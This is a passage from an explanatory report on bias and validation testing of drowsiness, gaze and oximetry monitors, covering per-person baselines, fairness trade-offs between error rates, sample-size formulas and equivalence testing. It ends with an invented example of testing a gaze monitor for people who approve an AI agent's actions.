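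Real drowsiness data are scarce, according to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025), and experiments differ in how they make people drowsy and how they measure it. In one dataset, people may count as drowsy when they rate themselves 7 or higher on a nine-point scale, and in another when they react slowly. Pooling the two would give the network contradictory examples. If most of the dark-skinned participants came from one dataset and most of the light-skinned ones from the other, the network could even learn to apply a different definition depending on skin colour.

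More data also can't restore detail that the sensor never captured. If a drooping eyelid covers the pupil, more pictures of drooping eyelids won't show where the pupil is, although they may help the software detect when it can't locate the pupil.

### Better sensors, or more of them

A better sensor can remove a cause of error that training data can't. The laser oximeters that read nearly the same in light and dark skin are an example, though they are still prototypes.

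Designers can instead add a sensor that fails for different people. Suppose a camera misses 50% of lapses in one group and a steering-based detector misses 60%. If their errors are independent and either can trigger a warning, together they miss 30%. The second sensor adds little if both fail for the same people. It also adds false alarms. If the two detectors give false alarms on 2% and 3% of checks, together they give them on about 5%.

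Detectors that use only signals from the vehicle can't misread a face, but their accuracy is unclear. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) rebuilt several published methods and tested them on open data. The best of the four methods tested classified 88% of cases correctly, but several results differed significantly from those in the original papers.

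The larger problem is that drivers give no useful steering signal when the car steers itself, so the extra sensor would be no help in hands-free mode, where the camera matters most. Simple attention alerts may do little in ordinary driving either. The Autopian's *That annoying coffee cup warning light on your dashboard* discusses crash data in which a package of Mazda safety features that included an attention alert did about three percentage points worse than the package without it. That difference may well be noise, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

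### A baseline for each person

In Dreißig, Baccour and colleagues (2020), *Driver Drowsiness Classification Based on Eye Blink and Head Movement Features*, a study from Mercedes-Benz, the software calculated eye closure as

eye closure = 1 − (distance between the eyelids / 12 mm)

The 12 mm is the iris width assumed for every driver. When wide awake, a driver whose lids are 12 mm apart scores 0, while a driver whose lids are 6 mm apart scores 0.5, or half closed. Both score 0.8, or 80% closed, when the gap is 2.4 mm, but by then the first driver's waking gap has narrowed by 80% and the second driver's by only 60%.

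Dreißig and colleagues corrected for such differences by treating the first ten minutes of each drive as that person's awake state and measuring changes from there. This matters because people differ from one another much more than the same person differs between sober and impaired. In *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance* (2025), Brown, Schmitt and colleagues had 36 people drive a simulator sober and after drinking, monitored by a camera system of the kind carmakers use. Alcohol narrowed the average eye opening by only 0.6 to 0.9 mm, from about 9.5 mm, while Euro NCAP's range of normal openings spans 6 mm.

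Brown and colleagues also used eye measurements to predict how much each driver wandered within the lane. A general model explained 36% of the variation, and one that also accounted for the driver and the stretch of road explained 56%. A baseline learned during driving would probably help less, because some of the improvement comes from the road information and a real car wouldn't start with data on its driver.

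Even a short calibration can reduce false alarms. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) asked people to sit still with their eyes open for five seconds, then counted an eye as closed when its height-to-width ratio fell below 75% of that person's average. The software correctly classified 98.9% of open eyes, up from 89.0%.

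Overall accuracy rose much less, from 91.7% to 93.2%, which suggests that misses increased. With the general threshold, the software recognised 95% of closed eyes. If all these figures come from the same mix of images, the personal threshold recognised only about 86%, so it missed about 14% of closed eyes instead of 5%. A looser cutoff might have given a better balance. Ersoy and colleagues also trained a neural network that reached 99.1% without personal calibration, but the same people may have appeared in its training and test images.

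The main danger of a baseline is that the monitor may record a drowsy state as normal. Suppose a driver's eyes usually open 10 mm, and the monitor warns when the average opening falls 30% below the baseline. With a baseline of 10 mm, it warns at 7 mm. But if the driver starts a night shift tired, with eyes open only 7 mm, the monitor uses 7 mm as the baseline and doesn't warn until 4.9 mm. Dreißig and colleagues avoided this by excluding participants who were drowsy at the start, which a carmaker can't do with its customers.

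Continuous adaptation carries a similar risk. Jang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, built a brain-wave detector that adjusts to a new person as data arrive, without a calibration session. It outperformed the other adaptive methods they tried. But a monitor that keeps adjusting could treat each stage of a driver's gradual slide into sleep as normal, unless its designers limit how far the baseline can move.

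A safer approach is to learn the baseline over many trips and give more weight to those when the driver's eyes were widest. The car then has to identify the driver. Subaru's system does this with face recognition, although not to set a drowsiness baseline, and 81% of owners with a profile said it recognised them most of the time or every time. If a car confused two members of a household, it would apply the wrong baseline to both, and face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. EU rules also require monitors to work without identifying the driver, so a carmaker there can't depend on a stored profile.

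### One threshold for two groups

Some designers might prefer to set a different threshold for each group. In an example with invented numbers, people in group A have an average eye opening of 10 mm when alert and 7 mm when drowsy. In group B, the averages are 9 mm and 6 mm. Within each group and state, openings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the monitor warns whenever the opening is below the threshold:

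| Group | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 mm | 2% | 16% |
| B | 8 mm | 16% | 2% |
| B | 7 mm | 2% | 16% |

With a threshold of 8 mm for everyone, an alert person in group B gets seven times as many false alarms as one in group A, while a drowsy person in group A is seven times as likely to get no warning as one in group B. Drowsiness narrows the eyes equally in both groups, so the errors differ only because the same threshold falls at a different point in each group's range.

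Lowering the threshold to 7 mm for group B gives it the same miss and false-alarm rates as group A. This works only because group B's readings are shifted by a constant amount. If they were also more scattered, no threshold could match both rates, and the designer would have to accept more misses or more false alarms in group B.

Groups are also a crude way to set thresholds. Someone in group B whose eyes open 11 mm would get the threshold meant for narrow eyes, and the monitor might miss a drowsy spell. A personal baseline or a direct measurement of eyelid aperture would avoid this.

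### Why race-based corrections are disputed

Medicine has tried correcting results by race. A widely used equation from 2009 estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, because Black participants in the data behind it had more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. A higher result means healthier kidneys, so a Black patient with an uncorrected result of 18 would get 21, which was too high to start building up waiting time for a transplant in the US, where the limit was 20.

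Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that the correction delayed care. Defenders replied that the equation would be less accurate for many Black patients without the correction. In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that leaves race out. On average, the new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in others, so the defenders were partly right.

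Correcting oximeters by race would be even cruder, because skin colour varies so much within each racial group. It would also not reduce the extra scatter in dark-skinned patients' readings.

To adjust for race, a car would first have to decide which race the driver belongs to. Ngxande and colleagues call such classifications "subjective and controversial". Grzelak and Brandao watched the videos in their audit and still could classify two of the participants only by comparing their own counts with the published totals. A driver might reasonably object to a car that guesses their race, even to give them fewer false alarms. The software doesn't need to guess race, because it already measures the driver's eyelids.

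### Which rates should be equal?

Equal treatment could mean equal miss rates, equal false alarm rates or alarms that are equally likely to be right. Designers generally can't achieve all three, even with a sensor that works equally well for everyone.

Suppose the monitor in the example has the same 16% miss rate and 2.3% false alarm rate for night drivers and day drivers. Night drivers are drowsy during 5% of checks. In 1,000 checks, the monitor gives about 42 correct alarms and 22 false ones, so 66% of its alarms are right. Day drivers are drowsy during 1% of checks. In 1,000 checks, they get about 8 correct alarms and 23 false ones, so 27% are right.

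The designer could make the alarms equally trustworthy by lowering the day drivers' threshold from 8 mm to about 7.3 mm. This would reduce their false alarm rate to 0.3% but raise their miss rate to 39%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) with the identity behind this conflict:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of checks on which the person really is drowsy, and V is the share of alarms that are right. If two groups have the same V and the same miss rate but a different p, their false alarm rates must differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for systems that give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the two exceptions, which are when the groups have the same p or when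 the system separates drowsy and alert states perfectly.

Designers therefore have to choose which error rate to equalize, based on what happens after an alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false alarm rates for a decision to detain someone. By the same reasoning, equal miss rates matter most for a monitor that only sounds a chime, while equal false alarm rates matter more if an alarm can cost someone a day's pay. Philosophers disagree even about this approach, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false alarm rates as a measure of fairness at all.

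Equal error rates can also be a bad goal if the designer reaches them by making the monitor worse. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes a method that equalises one error rate between groups while ensuring that a given score still indicates the same risk in each group. It randomly replaces some predictions for the better-read group with that group's average. In a car, this would discard good readings of some drivers, making them less safe without helping anyone else. A better rule is to set a maximum miss rate for every group, then reduce false alarms as far as possible without exceeding that rate.

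### When the instrument gets no reading

Software that can't find someone's eyes still has to respond in some way. Subaru's can sound its strongest drowsiness alarm, a continual beeping, if it doesn't detect open eyes. This protects a driver who has fallen asleep, but the alarm could keep beeping at an alert driver whose eyes are hidden. If the software instead treated the driver as attentive, it would fail to warn one who had fallen asleep.

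A separate "unknown" result avoids both mistakes. The camera in Dreißig and colleagues' study supplied a confidence signal with each eyelid measurement, so that a face hidden behind the steering wheel wouldn't count as a closed eye. The car can then tell the driver that it has no reliable reading, as Euro NCAP requires when the whole monitor stops working. This takes little extra work, but it doesn't catch every bad reading, because the software can assign high confidence to a wrong measurement.

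The driver also needs a fallback. The obvious one is to check for hands on the steering wheel, but AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) shows how slow that can be. Four researchers pretended to be distracted on a California motorway in four cars that were steering themselves. The two with camera monitoring alerted them after an average of 5 to 8 seconds. The two that relied on the steering wheel took about 50 seconds longer, enough to travel 0.9 miles at 65 mph. The cars dated from 2020 and 2021, and a carmaker could make the wheel check much more frequent, but a driver could still hold the wheel while reading a phone.

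A wheel check is therefore a poor reason to leave hands-free mode on. A better fallback is ordinary driving, with lane support and automatic braking fully active. The driver loses a convenience but keeps the use of the car. If the camera can't read a worker, an employer that requires monitoring should likewise offer another arrangement, such as a second operator or more frequent breaks. This costs more than moving the worker to another job, but the worker shouldn't have to change jobs because of the instrument's fault.

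Locking people out would be much worse. US law calls for future cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, either stopping sober drivers or failing to stop drunk ones. The number may be even higher, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and one error per 1,000 trips would mean 227 million errors.

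Such errors would be harder to bear if they fell repeatedly on the same people. If a system wrongly locks out a sober driver on one trip in 1,000 and the errors are spread evenly, someone who makes two trips a day is locked out about once every 500 days. If all the errors fall on the 1% of drivers whom the system reads worst, each of them is locked out about every five days. The average accuracy is the same in both cases. NHTSA adds that a car that detects impairment while moving can't simply stop, because stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous.

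### Relying less on attention

Every remedy so far is a way to make the monitor catch more lapses. Designers can also make a lapse less dangerous, which helps people whether or not the monitor reads them well.

In 2020, AAA drove five cars with automated steering and speed control for 4,000 miles and found some kind of problem about every 8 miles. At that rate, a driver who stops paying attention for 0.9 miles has roughly a one in nine chance of meeting a problem. If the automation had a problem only every 80 miles, the chance would fall to about one in 90. That improvement wouldn't require measuring anyone's eyelids, and in the earlier example it would cut undetected dangerous moments from 250 to 25 in the badly read group and from 50 to 5 in the other. The badly read group would still face five times the other group's risk, but both risks would be much smaller.

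The main objection is that people check reliable automation less. If drivers became inattentive twice as often, the two groups would have 10 and 50 undetected dangerous moments, still a fifth of the original risk. But drivers might also react more slowly when a problem came. Carmakers can avoid some of this by improving automatic braking without letting the driver do less, or by allowing hands-free driving only on roads where the car can handle a stationary vehicle.

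For AI systems that act only after a person approves, the equivalent is to make a bad approval easier to undo. If an AI agent prepares payments and the bank holds them for a day, a colleague has time to find a mistake that a tired reviewer missed. The delay is a nuisance for urgent payments, so a company might hold only the large ones.

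## How should a monitoring instrument be tested across its users?

Testers should recruit people whose traits are likely to confuse the instrument, count its errors for each person, and decide in advance how much worse it may perform for the group it reads worst. The number of people matters more than the number of readings. A test on ten volunteers can reveal a serious fault but can't show that a monitor works for everyone.

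The closest published procedure is standard 19795-10 from ISO/IEC (2024), a joint committee of two international standards bodies. It sets out how to measure whether a biometric system, such as face recognition, works worse for some demographic groups. It doesn't cover software that estimates a state such as attention, but most of its planning rules apply equally well to such software. A revision began in January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, so the details may change.

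### Write the plan first

Under the standard, testers must write down before the test which groups they will compare, which errors they will count, how large a difference matters and how many people they need. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results can usually find a way to make them look better, for example by merging the worst group with a larger one.

The standard doesn't set a limit on how large the gap can be. It leaves that to regulators and buyers, so a manufacturer could report a very large gap and still conform.

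Test conditions also have to be the same for every group. In its general standard on biometric testing, ISO/IEC (2021) describes a speech recording project in which the team had to take the equipment apart halfway through. They rebuilt it from the original wiring diagram, but it no longer recorded in quite the same way. If they had recorded all the men first and then all the women, the change would have looked like a difference between the sexes. Mixing the groups within each session avoids this.

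### Include people the instrument can't read

Testers should start from a list of everyone who will have to use the instrument. For a camera that monitors office workers, the list includes people who are blind, people whose eyes point in different directions and people who can't hold their head still.

Volunteers are often a poor match for that list. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, an older guide, warns that people with unusual features, people with disabilities and people in regular jobs may be under-represented, and that those who most dislike the technology are unlikely to volunteer. It suggests selecting unevenly from the volunteers so that known problem cases aren't too rare.

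Testers should also record how many people they invited and how many declined, failed calibration or dropped out. Otherwise the accuracy figures will cover only the people the monitor could read.

People who helped develop the instrument shouldn't count toward the test sample. The European Commission's drowsiness rule bars them from the minimum sample of ten participants, and a carmaker that adds some to a larger sample must pass the test both with and without their results.

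### Recruit by the trait that affects the signal

For a camera, the relevant traits include eyelid aperture, how much infrared light the skin reflects, glasses, eye make-up, hair over the eyes, and disabilities that affect the eyes or the position of the head. Ethnicity is a poor substitute for measuring these traits. A tester who needs people with narrow eyes and recruits ten East Asian drivers may find that most have apertures of 9 or 10 mm, which is not narrow.

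Testers should measure the trait used to group people separately from the instrument. ISO/IEC gives the example of eyelid aperture measured from the same picture that the system under test will analyse. If the lens distorts that picture, the distortion may both put the person in the wrong group and cause the system to make an error, which creates a false link between group and error. Measuring the aperture with a ruler or a second camera avoids this.

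It is still worth comparing groups protected by law, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity, age and disability, because the list of physical traits may be incomplete. In Grzelak and Brandao's audit, for example, the drowsiness detector did better on women than on men, which few people would have predicted from eyelids alone. An employer may also be held responsible for a gap between ethnic groups, whatever its physical cause. Testers should ask participants which groups they belong to, because guessing from a face can introduce the same kind of false link.

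### Check the reference measurement in each group

Tests of drowsiness monitors usually rely on people rating their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, so if a group underrates its sleepiness, some of the monitor's misses may not be counted. Whether groups of drivers use the scale differently seems to be an open question.

One way to check is to add a short reaction-time test and compare each person's speed with their own speed when rested, since older people tend to react more slowly even when wide awake. If people in one group who rate their sleepiness 7 react 20% more slowly than when rested, and people in another group who also choose 7 react 40% more slowly, the second group is probably underrating its sleepiness.

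The EU drowsiness rule has some useful safeguards. Carmakers must train every participant to use the scale in the same way. The rule also recommends muting the monitor during the test, because a warning could wake the participant before the next rating.

Another provision requires the carmaker to exclude a run when the monitor gives no warning and the participant's rating rises to 8 but then falls below 7, because the ratings are probably unreliable. This is reasonable for one person, but if one group gives such ratings more often, the rule will remove more of the monitor's possible misses in that group and could hide a gap. Testers should therefore report exclusions separately for each group. ISO/IEC's general standard already requires them to set exclusion criteria in advance and report how many samples they removed.

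### Count errors person by person

For each person, testers should record the share of lapses missed, the rate of false alarms and how often the instrument failed to get a reading. They can then average these figures over the people in each group.

Averaging the miss rate over trials can give a different answer from averaging it over people. Suppose nine people complete ten trials each and the monitor misses none, while a tenth person gives up after two trials, both of which the monitor missed. The miss rate is about 2% over trials (2 of 92) but 10% over people. The average over people better describes the risk to a new user, especially if people the monitor reads badly tend to give up early.

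The gap in miss rates between two groups can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. Miss rates of 10% and 20% differ by ten percentage points, or by a factor of two. A release decision should normally use the difference, because it shows how many extra lapses the instrument will miss. The ratio can make a tiny gap, such as 0.1% against 0.3%, look alarming.

For more than two groups, ISO/IEC's demographic standard offers two summaries. One compares the highest error rate with the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Either can help compare products, but a monitor that misses 60% of lapses in every group would get a perfect score on both. A test therefore also needs a maximum miss rate that applies to every group.

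### How many people are enough?

Suppose each of n people has one lapse and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for medical side effects:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

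| People tested, with no misses | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Euro NCAP's guidance suggests including two people with the darkest skin when testing distraction detection. A monitor that caught one lapse from each of them could still miss most lapses in people with similar skin.

For larger samples, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies within subgroups. A perfect result from 59 people therefore gives a limit of 5% for the whole population, but if only ten of them wear bifocals, the limit for bifocal wearers is 26%.

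Asking the same people to do more trials helps less than testing new people. If the monitor misreads someone's eyelids once, it will probably do so again. With n people and m trials each, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision is

effective sample = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one person's trials are to each other. It is 0 if the monitor has the same miss rate for everyone and 1 if it misses every trial for some people and none for others. If ρ is 0.5, 100 trials from ten people, ten each, count as only about 18 independent trials. Running 100 trials per person raises that to only about 20.

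Correlations this high occur in practice. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* used 13 measurements per child and found a ρ of 0.57. By the formula, each child's 13 measurements provided less information than two independent ones would. The ρ for children's weights can't be applied to gaze monitors, so testers have to estimate their own from a small pilot study.

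Repeated trials can still be worth the money, because recruiting people is expensive. Suppose it costs $200 to recruit someone and $10 to run a trial. With $21,000, a laboratory could test 100 people once, or 70 people ten times each. With a ρ of 0.5, the second plan gives an effective sample size of 127. It gives a more precise estimate of the average miss rate, but the first plan is more likely to include someone with a rare trait that makes the monitor fail.

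### No significant difference is not the same as equality

A test with only ten people in each group is too small to detect anything but a very large gap between the groups. Suppose a monitor misses one of ten people with wide eyes and four of ten with narrow eyes. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.30, well above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The manufacturer could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the observed gap is 30 percentage points and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 66.

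Equivalence testing avoids this problem. The tester sets the largest tolerable gap, then assumes that the real gap is at least that large. The instrument passes only if the data rule this out, which means the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap has to be below the limit. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test when only a higher miss rate in the second group would count against the instrument. The FDA's draft guidance for oximeters recommends much the same approach.

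Each group needs an effective sample of about

(1.645 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (limit − true gap)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected miss rates. The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing an instrument whose gap is at the limit to 5%. The value of z sets the chance of passing a good one, and is 0.84 for 80% or 1.645 for 95%.

If the monitor misses 10% of lapses in both groups and the limit is ten percentage points, the test needs an effective sample of about 111 per group to reach 80% power. With a limit of five points it needs about 445, because halving the limit quadruples the sample. A manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to argue for a generous limit, and the regulator or buyer should set it according to the harm a miss can do.

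### Combinations of traits

A monitor might work for people with narrow eyes and for people with thick glasses but fail for a person who has both. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With three bands each for eyelid aperture, skin, eyewear and age, and two sexes, there are 162 combinations. Testing 59 people in each would require 9,558 people.

Partial pooling is a compromise. A statistical model predicts each combination's miss rate from its separate traits and mixes that prediction with the combination's own result:

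estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

The weight w is larger when the combination includes more people and when combinations' true rates tend to differ more from the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 10% miss rate for people with narrow eyes and thick glasses, and true rates typically differ from predictions by about ten points. If the monitor misses two of four such people, w is about 0.3 and the estimate is 22%. If it misses 20 of 40, w is about 0.8 and the estimate is 43%.

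This prevents testers from drawing strong conclusions from four people, but it can also make a real failure look mild when few people have the combination. An estimate of 22% where the model predicted 10% is a good reason to recruit more people with narrow eyes and thick glasses before release.

### A gaze monitor for people who approve an AI agent's actions

A company might have an AI agent that proposes changes to live servers and a reviewer who approves or rejects them. A panel lists what each change will do, and a camera-based monitor checks whether the reviewer looked at the panel before pressing "approve". If they didn't, the software holds the change and prompts them to look. The monitor can't detect whether the reviewer understood the panel, so the company also needs to plant errors and check whether the reviewer catches them.

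A miss occurs when the monitor records that a reviewer looked at a change but they didn't. The company estimates that each reviewer handles 10,000 changes a year and approves 2% of them, or 200, without looking. If 1% of the agent's proposals are harmful, each reviewer approves two harmful changes a year without looking, or ten in five years. The company will accept the monitor missing one of those ten, so it sets the maximum miss rate at 10%. It also allows a gap of at most five percentage points between groups. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds, so the maximum false alarm rate is higher, at 15%. The upper confidence limit for each of these three measures must be below its maximum.

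The company recruits people with narrow eyes (6 to 8 mm), bifocals or varifocals, dark skin, or an eye condition such as a drooping lid or strabismus, plus a comparison group with none of these traits. Blind reviewers can't use the monitor, so the company could instead check whether their screen reader has read the panel aloud.

The laboratory has to establish where each participant is looking. It shows a tiny number either on the panel or beside it, and the participant reads the number aloud. Most people can do this only by looking straight at the number, but some people with damaged central vision read by looking slightly to one side, so the laboratory has to check separately where they are looking. Each participant does ten trials looking at the panel and ten looking beside it.

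A pilot suggests a miss rate of 4% and a ρ of 0.25. The company will compare four groups with the comparison group, and all four have to pass. If an equally good monitor had an 80% chance of passing each comparison, it would pass all four only 41% of the time, assuming the results were independent. The company therefore chooses a 95% chance for each:

effective sample = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.05² ≈ 332

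With ten trials each and a ρ of 0.25, that takes about 108 people per group. The company recruits 110, or at most 550 in total, since one person can count in more than one trait group. These are the invented results, with 95% upper limits in brackets:

| Group | People with no reading | Misses | Gap in points | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0 | 4% (5.8%) | – | 3% |
| Narrow eyes | 1 | 5% (6.9%) | 1 (3.6) | 9% |
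| Bifocals or varifocals | 4 | 9% (11.6%) | 5 (8.1) | 4% |
| Dark skin | 0 | 4% (5.8%) | 0 (2.5) | 3% |
| Eye condition | 13 | 7% (9.3%) | 3 (5.9) | 6% |

The monitor passes the test for people with dark skin. It also passes for people with narrow eyes, because the upper limit for their false alarm rate is 11.6%, below the 15% maximum. However, they will get three times as many needless prompts as the comparison group.

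The instrument fails the test for people with eye conditions, even though its miss rate for them is not significantly higher than for the comparison group. The data are compatible with a gap of up to 5.9 points, and the company agreed to tolerate less than five. Testing more people is unlikely to help. If the true gap is three points, the company would need about 910 people with eye conditions, and as many in the comparison group, for a 95% chance of showing that the gap is below five.

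How the laboratory counts failures to read also matters for this group. The monitor correctly flagged 13 of the 110 people as unreadable, so the table doesn't count their trials as misses but keeps them in the total. Without those people, the miss rate is 7.9% and its upper limit is 10.5%, above the maximum of 10%. The plan should specify in advance which figure decides the result. The figure that excludes them is more relevant to reviewers who will rely on the monitor.

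The monitor fails both limits for bifocal and varifocal wearers. Eleven of the 110 wearers account for 77 of the group's 99 misses. The monitor missed seven of ten trials for each of them, perhaps because the edge of a lens crosses the pupil when they look down. Because so few people account for most of the misses, ρ in this group is nearly 0.5, and the upper limit for misses should be about 12.3% instead of 11.6%.

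The company decides not to release the monitor yet. It adds a two-minute check when each reviewer first sets up the camera, in which the reviewer looks beside the panel 20 times. The monitor switches on only if it misses at most two of these looks. About 96% of people with a true miss rate of 4% would pass this check, compared with about 4% of people with a miss rate of 30% and almost nobody with a rate of 70%. Repeated trials are useful here because the check measures how well the monitor reads one person.

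Without those 11 people, the miss rate among bifocal and varifocal wearers would have been about 2%. But the company found this pattern after seeing the results, so it has to confirm it by repeating the test on new people, with the setup check in place. The new test includes a comparison group and two trait groups, one of people with bifocals or varifocals and one of people with eye conditions. If both trait groups pass, the company releases the monitor. Anyone who fails the setup check or doesn't want the camera gets a second reviewer for a sample of their approvals, and doesn't have to explain why.

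### After release

Earlier test results may not hold after a software update, because a new version may place the eyelids more accurately on average but less accurately for narrow eyes. According to the FDA's draft, medical device manufacturers must revalidate software after changes. The cheapest first step is to run the new version on recordings from the original volunteers, if they agreed to this reuse. Because both tests use the same people, even a small change is easy to detect. But developers may gradually tune the software to those recordings, so the company also needs new volunteers from time to time.

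Daily records from users can show false alarms and failures to read, but the company has to check each reviewer's records separately. Suppose an update raises the false alarm rate from 9% to 19% for 20 of 400 reviewers and leaves the others unchanged. The overall average rises by only half a percentage point.

Misses don't show up in these records, but repeating the setup check every few months would find many of them. Carmakers have a harder task because EU rules may require the data to stay inside the vehicle. They could pay a varied group of volunteers to drive with recording equipment after each major update.

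An independent laboratory should choose the participants and run the release test. A manufacturer that picks its own volunteers can favour people its software reads well, perhaps without meaning to. The laboratory should also keep some recordings secret, since ISO/IEC's general standard requires algorithms to be tested on data their developers haven't seen.

An outside laboratory can also protect participants' privacy. Testing for selective failure means collecting data about skin, ethnicity and disability that many people wouldn't want their employer to have. The laboratory can keep those data and give the company only group results. Even group results can identify someone if only two of a company's 400 reviewers have a particular eye condition, so testing volunteers from outside the company is better. The same ISO/IEC standard says testers should never release participants' identities,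 and that the plan may need a way for people to have their data deleted.

Some people will refuse to give sensitive data, and testers shouldn't force them or guess their answers. Testers can still include these participants in the overall results and report how many declined, so that readers can judge how much the missing data might have changed the group comparisons.

### Cost, endless subgroups and delay

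Testing 550 people at a desk for half an hour each is affordable for a product with thousands of users, but it is much less realistic to keep 550 people awake until they struggle to stay alert in a driving simulator.

Carmakers can reduce the cost by testing eyelid measurement and drowsiness prediction separately. They could ask several hundred alert people to close their eyes by set amounts and check whether the camera measures the eyelids equally well in every group. They could then use a smaller number of sleepy people to check whether those measurements predict drowsiness. The first test would catch many of the failures that drivers with narrow eyes complain about. It wouldn't show that the measurements predict drowsiness equally well for everyone, because people's eyelids may behave differently as they get sleepy.

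Adding more people to a test also stops helping at some point. ISO/IEC notes that as the sample grows, errors from unrealistic conditions or biased recruitment eventually exceed those from having too few people. Testing a car's camera with 200 drivers on dark roads would probably reveal more than testing it with 2,000 in a bright laboratory.

There is always another subgroup to test, and requiring a monitor to pass for all of them would block good products. If a monitor had a 95% chance of passing for each of 30 subgroups, it would pass all 30 only about 21% of the time, even if it worked equally well for everyone. Testers should base the release decision on a few groups, chosen according to how the sensor works and what the law requires, and use the others to look for problems. Ngxande and colleagues' grid of similar faces, coloured by error, can help find a badly read group that nobody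 had thought to test.

Generated faces can extend the search to rare combinations. But ISO/IEC requires testers to report results from artificial data separately, and warns that such data can be biased when used to test software that models faces in a similar way. Where the task allows it, checking the monitor on each user during setup is more direct, because it can find a person the monitor reads badly even if they belong to no listed group.

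The hardest objection to answer is that drivers can die while more testing delays a useful monitor. If a monitor only sounds a chime, its failures probably do limited harm, and a carmaker could reasonably release it after a smaller test. The argument for a smaller test is much weaker when the car acts on the monitor's reading. A carmaker could start with warnings alone, keep lane support fully active for every driver, and let the camera's reading reduce that support only after the monitor has passed testing for each group of drivers.
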